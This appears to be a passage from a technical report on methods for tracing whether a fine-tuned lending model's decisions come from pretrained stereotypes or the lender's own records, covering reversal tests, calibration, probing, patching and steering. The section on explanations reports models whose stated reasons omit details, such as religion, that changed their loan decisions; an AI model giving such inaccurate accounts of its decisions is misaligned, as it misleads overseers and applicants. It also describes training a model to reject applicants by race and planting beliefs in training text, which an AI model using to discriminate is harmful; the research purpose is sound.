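Another test uses applicants the lender kept out of training. It compares the original model's zero-shot predictions for them with those of the fine-tuned model and of a local-only model, such as boosted trees trained on the lender's loans. The lender then looks only at the applicants for whom the zero-shot and local-only predictions lead to different decisions.

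The ten applicants in this table are invented as an illustration. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 8%.

| Applicant and loan purpose | Zero-shot risk | Local-only risk | Fine-tuned risk | Fine-tuned decision matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman, engine repair | 13% | 5% | 11% | Zero-shot |
| Fisherman, new nets | 12% | 6% | 10% | Zero-shot |
| Fisherman, larger boat | 15% | 7% | 12% | Zero-shot |
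| Fisherman, house repair | 11% | 5% | 9% | Zero-shot |
| Shopkeeper, stock | 12% | 6% | 7% | Local-only |
| Shopkeeper, van | 11% | 5% | 6% | Local-only |
| Builder, tools | 14% | 6% | 7% | Local-only |
| Teacher, car | 4% | 10% | 9% | Local-only |
| Teacher, kitchen | 5% | 11% | 10% | Local-only |
| Nurse, car | 4% | 9% | 9% | Local-only |

The fine-tuned decision matches the zero-shot decision in four of the ten cases, all of them fishermen. On average, the fine-tuned risk lies 68% of the way from the local-only risk to the zero-shot risk for fishermen, and 14% of the way for everyone else. These percentages can be read as rough prior weights.

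Applicants on whom the two sources agree can't contribute to this estimate, because mixing two equal risks in any proportion gives the same risk. Including them can also hide how often the model departs from the local records. Suppose the two sources lead to the same decision for 95% of applicants, and the fine-tuned model always makes that decision too. If it matches the local-only model for 97% of all applicants, it matches in just two of every five disputed cases, even though the overall figure suggests that it follows the local records almost completely.

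Testing only cases where the local-only model and the zero-shot model disagree can make the prior look stronger than it is. In some of these cases, the local-only model is wrong by chance, and a model with less random error would be closer to the zero-shot answer without using any general knowledge. The lender can measure this effect by training two local-only models on separate halves of its loans, using one to select the disputed cases, and checking how often the other matches the zero-shot decision on them. The prior is a likely explanation only if the fine-tuned model matches the zero-shot decision clearly more often than the second local-only model does.

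The zero-shot risks may also be too high or too low for everyone, causing disagreements unrelated to fishermen. Adjusting them to match the lender's overall default rate, as a hospital can do with a local disease rate, removes most of these disagreements. Those caused by differences between kinds of model are harder to remove. For example, boosted trees may miss something in a loan officer's notes that a language model can use. The copy fine-tuned on coded names is therefore a useful second local-only model, because it is also a language model.

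This three-way comparison is a proposal. Its parts are familiar, but none of the studies described so far has used it to find the source of a fine-tuned model's lending decisions. The comparison also doesn't show which source is right. For example, if the four fishermen in the table later default, the prior improved those decisions.

### Reversing one relation in the training records

If the lender can repeat the fine-tuning, it can also measure how much contrary evidence it takes to change the model's predictions. It picks a relation found in both general knowledge and its own records, such as the link between high debts and default, and reverses it in a larger share of the training loans each time. To reverse a loan, it ranks borrowers by debt and gives the borrower the debt level from the same position at the other end of the ranking, so the most indebted borrower gets the debts of the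 least indebted. It leaves the outcomes unchanged, so the overall default rate stays the same.

After each round of fine-tuning, the lender submits pairs of test applications that differ only in debt, and plots the difference in predicted risk against the share of loans reversed. Suppose high debt adds 10 percentage points of risk in both the real records and the prior. If predictions are a weighted average of the two sources, the plot would show these differences, in percentage points.

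| Share of loans reversed | Prior weight 0 | Prior weight 0.33 | Prior weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 25% | +5 | +6.7 | +8 |
| 50% | 0 | +3.3 | +6 |
| 75% | −5 | 0 | +4 |
| 100% | −10 | −3.3 | +2 |

Without a prior, the line crosses zero when half the loans are reversed, because the records then contain no link between debt and default. A prior delays the crossing. If the line crosses zero at a share s, then

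prior weight = 1 − 1/(2s)

so a crossing at 75% gives a weight of 0.33. If the weight is above 0.5, the predictions never reverse, even when every loan contradicts the prior. The result holds for one relation and one training recipe. Debt matters for every borrower, so the result also says little about the prior weight for 40 fishermen.

This use of the method is a proposal, but an earlier study also varied the share of decisive examples. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports 3,471 fine-tuning runs on 13 versions of RoBERTa. Most of the training examples fitted two rules equally well, one based on a linguistic feature and the other on a surface feature such as sentence length. The researchers then added examples that fitted only the linguistic rule. For one such rule, the standard RoBERTa model needed 10 of these in 10,000, while versions with less pretraining needed 100 or never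 adopted the rule. The added examples supported a rule that pretraining favours, whereas the lender would measure how much evidence it takes to overturn one.

Experiments with reversed answers show how to interpret the start of such a curve. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, every method scored below chance at first when "yes" and "no" were swapped. A model that simply didn't know the task would score near chance, so a score well below chance indicates a prior. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored closer to chance than the methods that put examples in the prompt. The paper explains that the prompt-based methods were already solving the puzzle but answering with the old labels. A score near chance can therefore mean that a model hasn't learned the task, rather than that its prior is weak.

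The same problem affects Krishna Kumar's experiments with small prompted models. On two sets of film reviews, about 52% of predictions matched the reversed labels in the prompt. Guessing between two labels would give about the same figure, though he describes the result as partly following the examples. His separate measure of "semantic override" was zero for every model because it required a prediction to match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

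A model must perform well on the original records before its response to altered ones can show much about which source it uses. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) makes this point about prompted models that answer questions from databases with altered facts. Instruction tuning raised one model's accuracy on the original databases from 5% to 68%. Before tuning, the model had almost no accuracy to lose, so a small drop on the altered databases would not have shown that it followed the tables.

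Something other than a belief about debt may also cause a late crossing. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a feature's influence depends on the evidence in the fine-tuning data and how easily the pretrained model can extract it. The lender can check for such causes by repeating the reversal with coded names. If the coded copy crosses zero just as late, the meaning of the word "debt" is not the reason.

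Testing five shares, with three repeats of each and two sets of names, would take 30 fine-tuning runs. At the $8 and one hour per run that Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in their comparison of fairness methods, the runs would cost about $240 and take 30 hours. The lender should delete the altered models after the test because they have learned something false about its borrowers.

### Calibration in small groups

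A calibration check can reveal the influence of pretrained knowledge without further training. For each group of borrowers, the lender compares the average predicted risk with the share who defaulted, then checks whether the average is off in the direction of the model's zero-shot prediction.

| Group | Training loans | Zero-shot risk | Actual default rate | Fine-tuned risk | Lean towards zero-shot |
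|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishermen | 40 | 10% | 5% | 9% | 0.8 |
| Taxi drivers | 300 | 9% | 6% | 7.2% | 0.4 |
| Shopkeepers | 3,000 | 4% | 7% | 6.7% | 0.1 |
| Teachers | 9,000 | 3% | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The lean is the fine-tuned model's error divided by the zero-shot error:

lean = (fine-tuned risk − actual rate) / (zero-shot risk − actual rate)

A prior would produce a lean that shrinks as groups grow. The shopkeepers help rule out a model that simply overestimates everyone's risk, because their zero-shot risk is too low and their fine-tuned risk is slightly too low as well.

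Models without knowledge from text also make errors in small groups, because they treat a rare borrower partly like an average one. If the lender's overall default rate is 4%, this averaging would pull the fishermen's predicted risk down from 5%, while the prior would pull it up towards 10%. If the overall rate were 8%, both would pull it up, and the test couldn't distinguish them. The test is most informative for groups whose actual default rate lies between the overall rate and the zero-shot risk.

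Chance can also produce a false lean. Suppose the fishermen's true default rate is 7% and the fine-tuned model predicts 7%, but only 5% of the fishermen in the test default. With a zero-shot risk of 10%, the lean is (7 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 0.4, even though the model made no error, because both parts of the formula use the same unrepresentative sample. The lender can avoid this by splitting the test loans in two, using one half to check whether the zero-shot risk is too high or too low for each group and the other to check whether the fine-tuned risk errs in the same direction. Forty loans are too few to judge one group, so the lender should look for a pattern across many small groups.

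Fine-tuning can worsen calibration, so poor calibration alone is not evidence of a prior. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning substantially worsened calibration in most of the tabular models it tested. In one example from *TabTune* (2025), the calibration error of one such model, TabICL, rose to three or four times its earlier level. These models don't base their predictions on general text about borrowers, so stereotypes from such text are unlikely to be the cause. The direction of a model's errors is therefore more informative about a prior than their size.

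A lender can also track how much the model relies on its prior as training proceeds. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* uses prequential evaluation, in which a model predicts each new record before training on it. A lender could do this in batches, in date order, and plot the predicted risk for fishermen against the number of fishermen the model has trained on. If the line starts near the zero-shot risk and slowly approaches the local rate, the plot would show how quickly the prior loses influence.

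Checking calibration by subgroup is an established method, which Rahman and colleagues used to compare hospitals. Using the direction of the errors to identify the prior is a proposal based on the arithmetic of prior weight.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model why it refused a fisherman would be simpler, but its answer may not match what drove the decision, as Gemma's answers about debt showed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for details that changed models' decisions but were missing from their explanations. It used seven prompted models that wrote out their reasoning on loans, hiring and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the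 decision changed. In one pair of applications, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

A model's explanations can still help predict its decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 prompted models explain their decisions on subjects such as income, heart disease and staff turnover. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. With the explanations, they made 11% to 37% fewer wrong predictions. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had reached the same decision.

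But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In the income task, explanations were about 1.25 times as likely to do this when the two cases differed in occupation, and about 1.4 times as likely when they differed in education. Differences in sex or race had no such effect. A lender worried about fishermen needs explanations about occupation, where they may be less reliable than usual.

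Neither study tested models fine-tuned on an organisation's outcomes, and those models may give worse explanations. For example, a lender's training records contain outcomes but no reasons, so fine-tuning on them can change the model's decisions without correcting its explanations.

An explanation, even an accurate one, can show the lender which detail mattered, but not where the model learned to use it. "Seasonal income makes repayment less certain" could describe a pattern in general text or in the lender's loans.

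Explanations are more useful as suggestions for what to test. The lender can ask the model for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, then make that change and see whether the decision reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that reversed their decisions. A prompt that guided the models with rationales made the suggested changes look more like a person's, but less likely to reverse the decision.

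### One week without access to the weights

The tests that need no retraining come first below because they show which groups are worth testing with retraining. All the tests are for a team that can fine-tune the vendor's models but can't see their weights. If the current model was trained on every loan, the team first has to redo the fine-tuning without the test loans.

| Day | Work | Standing of the method |
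|---|---|---|
| Monday | Set aside recent loans with known outcomes. Run the fine-tuned model on them twice, unchanged, to measure random variation. Get zero-shot predictions and train a local-only model. | Established |
| Tuesday | List the cases where the zero-shot and local-only decisions differ, and count by group which one the fine-tuned model matches. | Proposal |
| Wednesday | Check calibration by group and whether errors lean towards the zero-shot risk. Start fine-tuning copies with coded names overnight. | Subgroup calibration is established; the lean is a proposal |
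| Thursday | Compare the named and coded copies' predictions for the groups that stood out, using several code assignments. | Established in research on public tables |
| Friday | Reverse one important relation in 50%, 75% and 100% of the training loans, with both real and coded names. | Proposal based on established experiments |

If the results conflict, the team should give the most weight to the comparison between named and coded copies, because those copies have the same architecture, records and training recipe. The team should fine-tune each copy at least three times, since a difference of 3 points means little if repeated runs of the same copy differ by 2. If the vendor doesn't allow fine-tuning, the team can still do the work planned for Monday to Wednesday, apart from the coded copies. It can then rename columns in new applications as a rough check, but it can't tell whether any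 change in the predictions comes from losing general knowledge or from losing what the model learned from the lender's own loans.

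## Looking inside the model for the source of a prediction

A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can read the numbers the model computes on the way to a prediction, change them, and see whether the prediction changes. It can also compare the original and fine-tuned models layer by layer.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. These lists are the model's internal activity. Each layer reads them and adds to their numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Information about a borrower's occupation enters at the word "fisherman", and later layers can carry it to the final token.

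### A probe shows what information is present

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a trait from a model's internal activations. To find out whether its model represents which applicants are fishermen, the lender could invent several hundred applications, half of them from fishermen, and save the final token's activations at one layer for each. It would train a logistic regression on some of these activations to pick out the fishermen, then test it on the rest. Invented applications are enough because the probe doesn't need repayment outcomes.

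If the probe does well on new applications, that layer contains information about occupation, but the model might not use it. Suppose the layer's activity consists of two numbers, a for the borrower's debts and b for whether he is a fisherman, and the risk score is 2a + 0b. A probe can read from b whether he is a fisherman, but changing b never changes the score.

Probes can also pick up traits that the text doesn't mention. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) split the activity of two prompted Gemma 2 models into thousands of features, then trained a probe on those features to tell from hospital discharge notes whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. A single feature predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African American", but also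 to mentions of cocaine and incarceration.

### Activation patching shows what the model uses

Activation patching copies internal activity from one case into another to see whether the answer changes. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. Run an application from a fisherman. The predicted risk is 12%.
2. Change "fisherman" to "electrician", run it again and save the activity. The risk is 7%.
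3. Run the fisherman's application once more, but at one chosen layer and token, replace the activity with the electrician's.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation and read the new risk.

If the risk falls to 8%, the copied activity carries (12 − 8) / (12 − 7), or 80%, of the effect of occupation. If the risk stays at 12%, the model either doesn't use the information at that point or has another copy of it elsewhere. The choice of layer matters because replacing the activity for "fisherman" before the first layer is the same as changing the word, and replacing the final token's activity after the last layer just copies the answer.

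A related method, steering, adds a chosen pattern to the model's activity, often at much more than its normal strength. This can show that the pattern is able to change an answer, but not that it normally does. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature linked to Black patients, the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. They chose that strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers.

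They then removed the race features from more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a disease from hospital notes. This changed the strength of the models' yes-or-no answers by at most 2.9%. Stating the patient's race still shifted those answers, so race must have affected them in ways the removed features didn't capture.

### Sex and race in a clinical model

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct, a prompted model, represents patients' sex and race. When the model invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers copied the activations for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" into those for the disease name at layer 18. This didn't work at normal strength, but at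 double strength every invented patient was a man.

Activity from the word "prostate" had the same effect, even outside medicine. It changed the model's "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing. The model therefore seems to have a general internal signal for "male" that a disease can trigger as easily as the word "male" can.

Race was spread more widely across the layers than sex. Both an early layer (4) and some middle layers (18 to 20) affected it, and patching a single layer changed the patient's race less reliably than it changed sex. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

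The effects on clinical judgements were much smaller than those on invented patients. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and patched in a sex. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when they were patched as female than as male. In a similar test of race, it did so 8.25 points more often when they were patched as Black than as white, though the difference varied a lot between prompts. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the difference between the sexes may partly reflect a true base rate.

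Patching also moved the correct diagnosis in the model's ranked list by an average of 0.24 places between male and female patients and 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Each comparison used only one medical case, so neither shows a general pattern.

### Equal mortgage approvals with race still inside

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The prompted model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. An audit of its outputs, like the audits of earlier mortgage models, would have found no bias.

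The names still affected the model's internal activity. The average difference in activity between the two groups grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The difference was only about 1% of the size of the activity at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the later growth probably reflects an overall increase in activity. The paper instead describes the growth as the model amplifying race.

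To test whether this trace could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of the average difference to individual applications:

new activity = old activity + strength × average difference

In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applicants with White names. Pushing the model's activity for these applicants towards the pattern for Black names at layers 18 to 24, with a strength of 40, turned almost all of those approvals into denials. Pushing its activity for denied applicants with Black names towards the pattern for White names produced few approvals.

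This asymmetry differed between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was most effective at changing approvals for applicants with Black names. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable reversals, because steering stopped it from answering in the required format.

A strength of 1 corresponds to the average change in activity from changing a name. At a strength of 40, the added pattern is about 40% as large as the activity itself, far larger than any change a name would cause. The experiment therefore shows that activity linked to race can change decisions, but the equal approval rates suggest that it had little net effect under the ordinary prompt. The asymmetry is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been more certain of its denials than of its approvals.

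As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. Those average differences were much smaller, so applying the same multiple made the intervention weaker. A random pattern as large as the racial one would have been a better control.

More realistic changes can also expose hidden bias. When prompted to consider how well an applicant's name and region matched those of successful past borrowers, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. In hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding details such as company culture brought back race and gender gaps of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests. A lender should therefore repeat its paired audit whenever it changes the prompt.

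Tripathy and Buckmann also used LoRA to train Gemma to reject applicants with Black names. A correction of 5,888 numbers in one layer, trained on 500 pairs, was enough. The result is a fine-tuned decision model, but it was trained to discriminate rather than to predict repayment. The researchers don't report doing the same with an arbitrary split of names, so it isn't clear whether the racial information already in the model made the task easier.

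### Reducing a racial gap from inside

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) examined how race was represented across the layers of five open models from 2024, also without fine-tuning them. They compared the models' activity on sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", and extracted the main pattern in the differences at each layer. When Mistral decided whether to approve a loan, this pattern was strongest in the last few layers. When it set an interest rate, the pattern was also strong in some very early layers. The name of an applicant's university also activated the pattern, which suggests that the models treated the university as a sign of race.

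The researchers then added or subtracted some of this pattern at each layer to bring the two groups' interest rates together. The table shows the average difference in rate between otherwise identical Black and white applicants, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), when the prompt included detailed financial information.

| Model | Race stated | Race suggested by university |
|---|---|---|
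| Command R | 23.5 → 12.8 | 22.1 → 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 → 12.0 | 12.2 → 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 6.1 | 3.6 → 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 → 9.5 | 16.2 → 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 → 3.9 | 1.3 → 1.3 |

Across these and a simpler set of prompts, the gap fell by 33% on average and by about 70% in the best cases. These figures are probably too favourable, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength and direction of each correction that worked best on the simulated applicants, and they describe no test on new ones. The options included a strength of zero, so the correction could never make the average gap worse.

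The best correction also changed with the prompt. For Mistral with race stated, it was −0.04 with the simple prompt and +0.06 with the detailed one, so a lender that tuned the correction on one prompt could widen the gap on another. Closing a gap also doesn't ensure that the rates reflect the risk of default. In one example, the correction moved white applicants' rates to match those of Black applicants, without any evidence about which rates better reflected that risk.

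### A direction that sets reliance on the prompt

Some researchers have looked for where a model chooses between two sources of information, rather than where it represents a trait such as race. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital, with an instruction either to follow the statement or to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this task, then used patching to find where the instruction took effect.

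A single direction in the activity at layer 16 largely controlled the choice. If h is the activity, u the direction (with length 1) and c the chosen setting, the intervention is

new activity = h + (c − u·h) u

This sets the activity along u to c and leaves everything else unchanged. With c = 6, the model tended to answer "London", and with c = −6, "Paris". Without instructions in the prompt, the model answered correctly under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% for the fine-tuned model with written instructions. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the version that Minder and colleagues had not fine-tuned, and they found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral.

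The questions covered facts and arithmetic, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a fine-tuned decision system. It might help a lender that puts recent loans in the prompt. But it only distinguishes the prompt from what is stored in the weights, and after fine-tuning, the weights hold both general knowledge and the lender's own records. Turning the setting towards stored knowledge would not show which of the two the model was using.

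### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

To separate those two, the lender has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, do this for each prompt. At every layer, they feed the fine-tuned model's activity into both the original layer and the fine-tuned one. The original layer's output counts as the pretraining part, and the difference between the two outputs counts as the fine-tuning part. They add up each part over all layers for the final token, and calculate

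fine-tuning share = size of fine-tuning part / (size of pretraining part + size of fine-tuning part)

One minus this share is a different measure from the prior weight, and it can be high even when the prior weight is 0. Suppose the final activity has two numbers, one for handling language and one that raises the predicted risk when positive and lowers it when negative. The pretraining part is (10, 1) and the fine-tuning part is (0, −2). Adding up absolute values gives sizes of 11 and 2, so the pretraining share is 11/13, or 0.85. But fine-tuning has changed the second number from +1 to −1, which reverses the prediction. If a model trained only on local data would also give −1, the prior weight is 0.

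The pretraining part also includes the original layers' responses to changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers. If the lender started from a model that could already follow instructions, the pretraining part includes the effects of post-training as well.

Nuti and colleagues tested the measure on chat models of up to 13 billion parameters. As expected, the fine-tuning share was lower for ordinary web text than for conversations, and it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models. They did not test the measure on a model fine-tuned for lending, hiring or medical decisions. Fadlon and Bar, working with tabular data, replaced pretrained layers with random ones. This method measures how much the pretrained layers add to average accuracy, but it can't explain the prediction for an individual borrower.

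A lender could copy internal activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one. If inserting the original activity at one layer raised a fisherman's predicted risk from 6% to 10%, the changes fine-tuning made up to that layer had helped to lower it. This proposed method would show where fine-tuning changed the prediction, but it would not give a single figure for how much of the prediction came from pretraining.

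### Tracing a prediction to training text

Influence methods estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would differ if the developer had left one document out of training. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended these methods to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the calculation practical for models with up to 3 billion parameters.

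The calculation first estimates how removing a document would shift the pretrained weights, then how much of that shift would remain after fine-tuning, and finally how the remaining shift would change the prediction. The second step assumes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the researchers add one for the calculation.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the method could find the sentences that stated a fact the model had been asked about. With suitable settings it beat the alternatives, but they describe its results as far from perfect. In one example, a model wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article the method ranked as most influential said the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. A document can therefore score as influential even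 when it contradicts the model's answer.

No one has tried the method on a fine-tuned decision system, and it suits isolated facts better than stereotypes. To save time, it scores only documents close in meaning to the question. The stereotype that fishermen are risky borrowers may come from millions of passages about storms, poverty and irregular pay, each with a tiny influence. Most developers also don't publish their pretraining text, so a lender would have nothing to search.

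### Results that depend on the layer and the model

The layers that mattered differed between models and tasks, as the table shows.

| Model | What researchers changed or traced | Layers with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Race in mortgage approvals | 18 to 24 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Race in mortgage approvals | Later layers |
| Mistral 7B | Race in interest rates | Some very early layers and the last few of 32 |
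| OLMo-7B | Sex of invented patients | 18 |
| OLMo-7B | Race of invented patients | 4 and 18 to 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt or stored knowledge | 16 of 32 |

In Gemma, race had a large effect at layer 20 but almost none at layer 40, so a lender that tested only one layer could have missed it. But searching dozens of layers and strengths will turn up some large effects by chance, so the lender should choose the layer on one set of applications and report the effect on another.

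Most of these models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and all are open. Nobody has shown that the same patterns hold in the largest commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. None of the studies applied these methods to a model fine-tuned on an organisation's own outcomes.

Researchers also have no agreed internal measure of how much of a prediction comes from pretraining. To test candidate measures, they would need models for which they already knew the answer. They could pretrain two small models on text that differed only in a planted belief about fishermen, then fine-tune both on the same loan data. Comparing the two models' predictions would show how much of the planted belief survived, and a good internal measure should recover that amount from one model alone.
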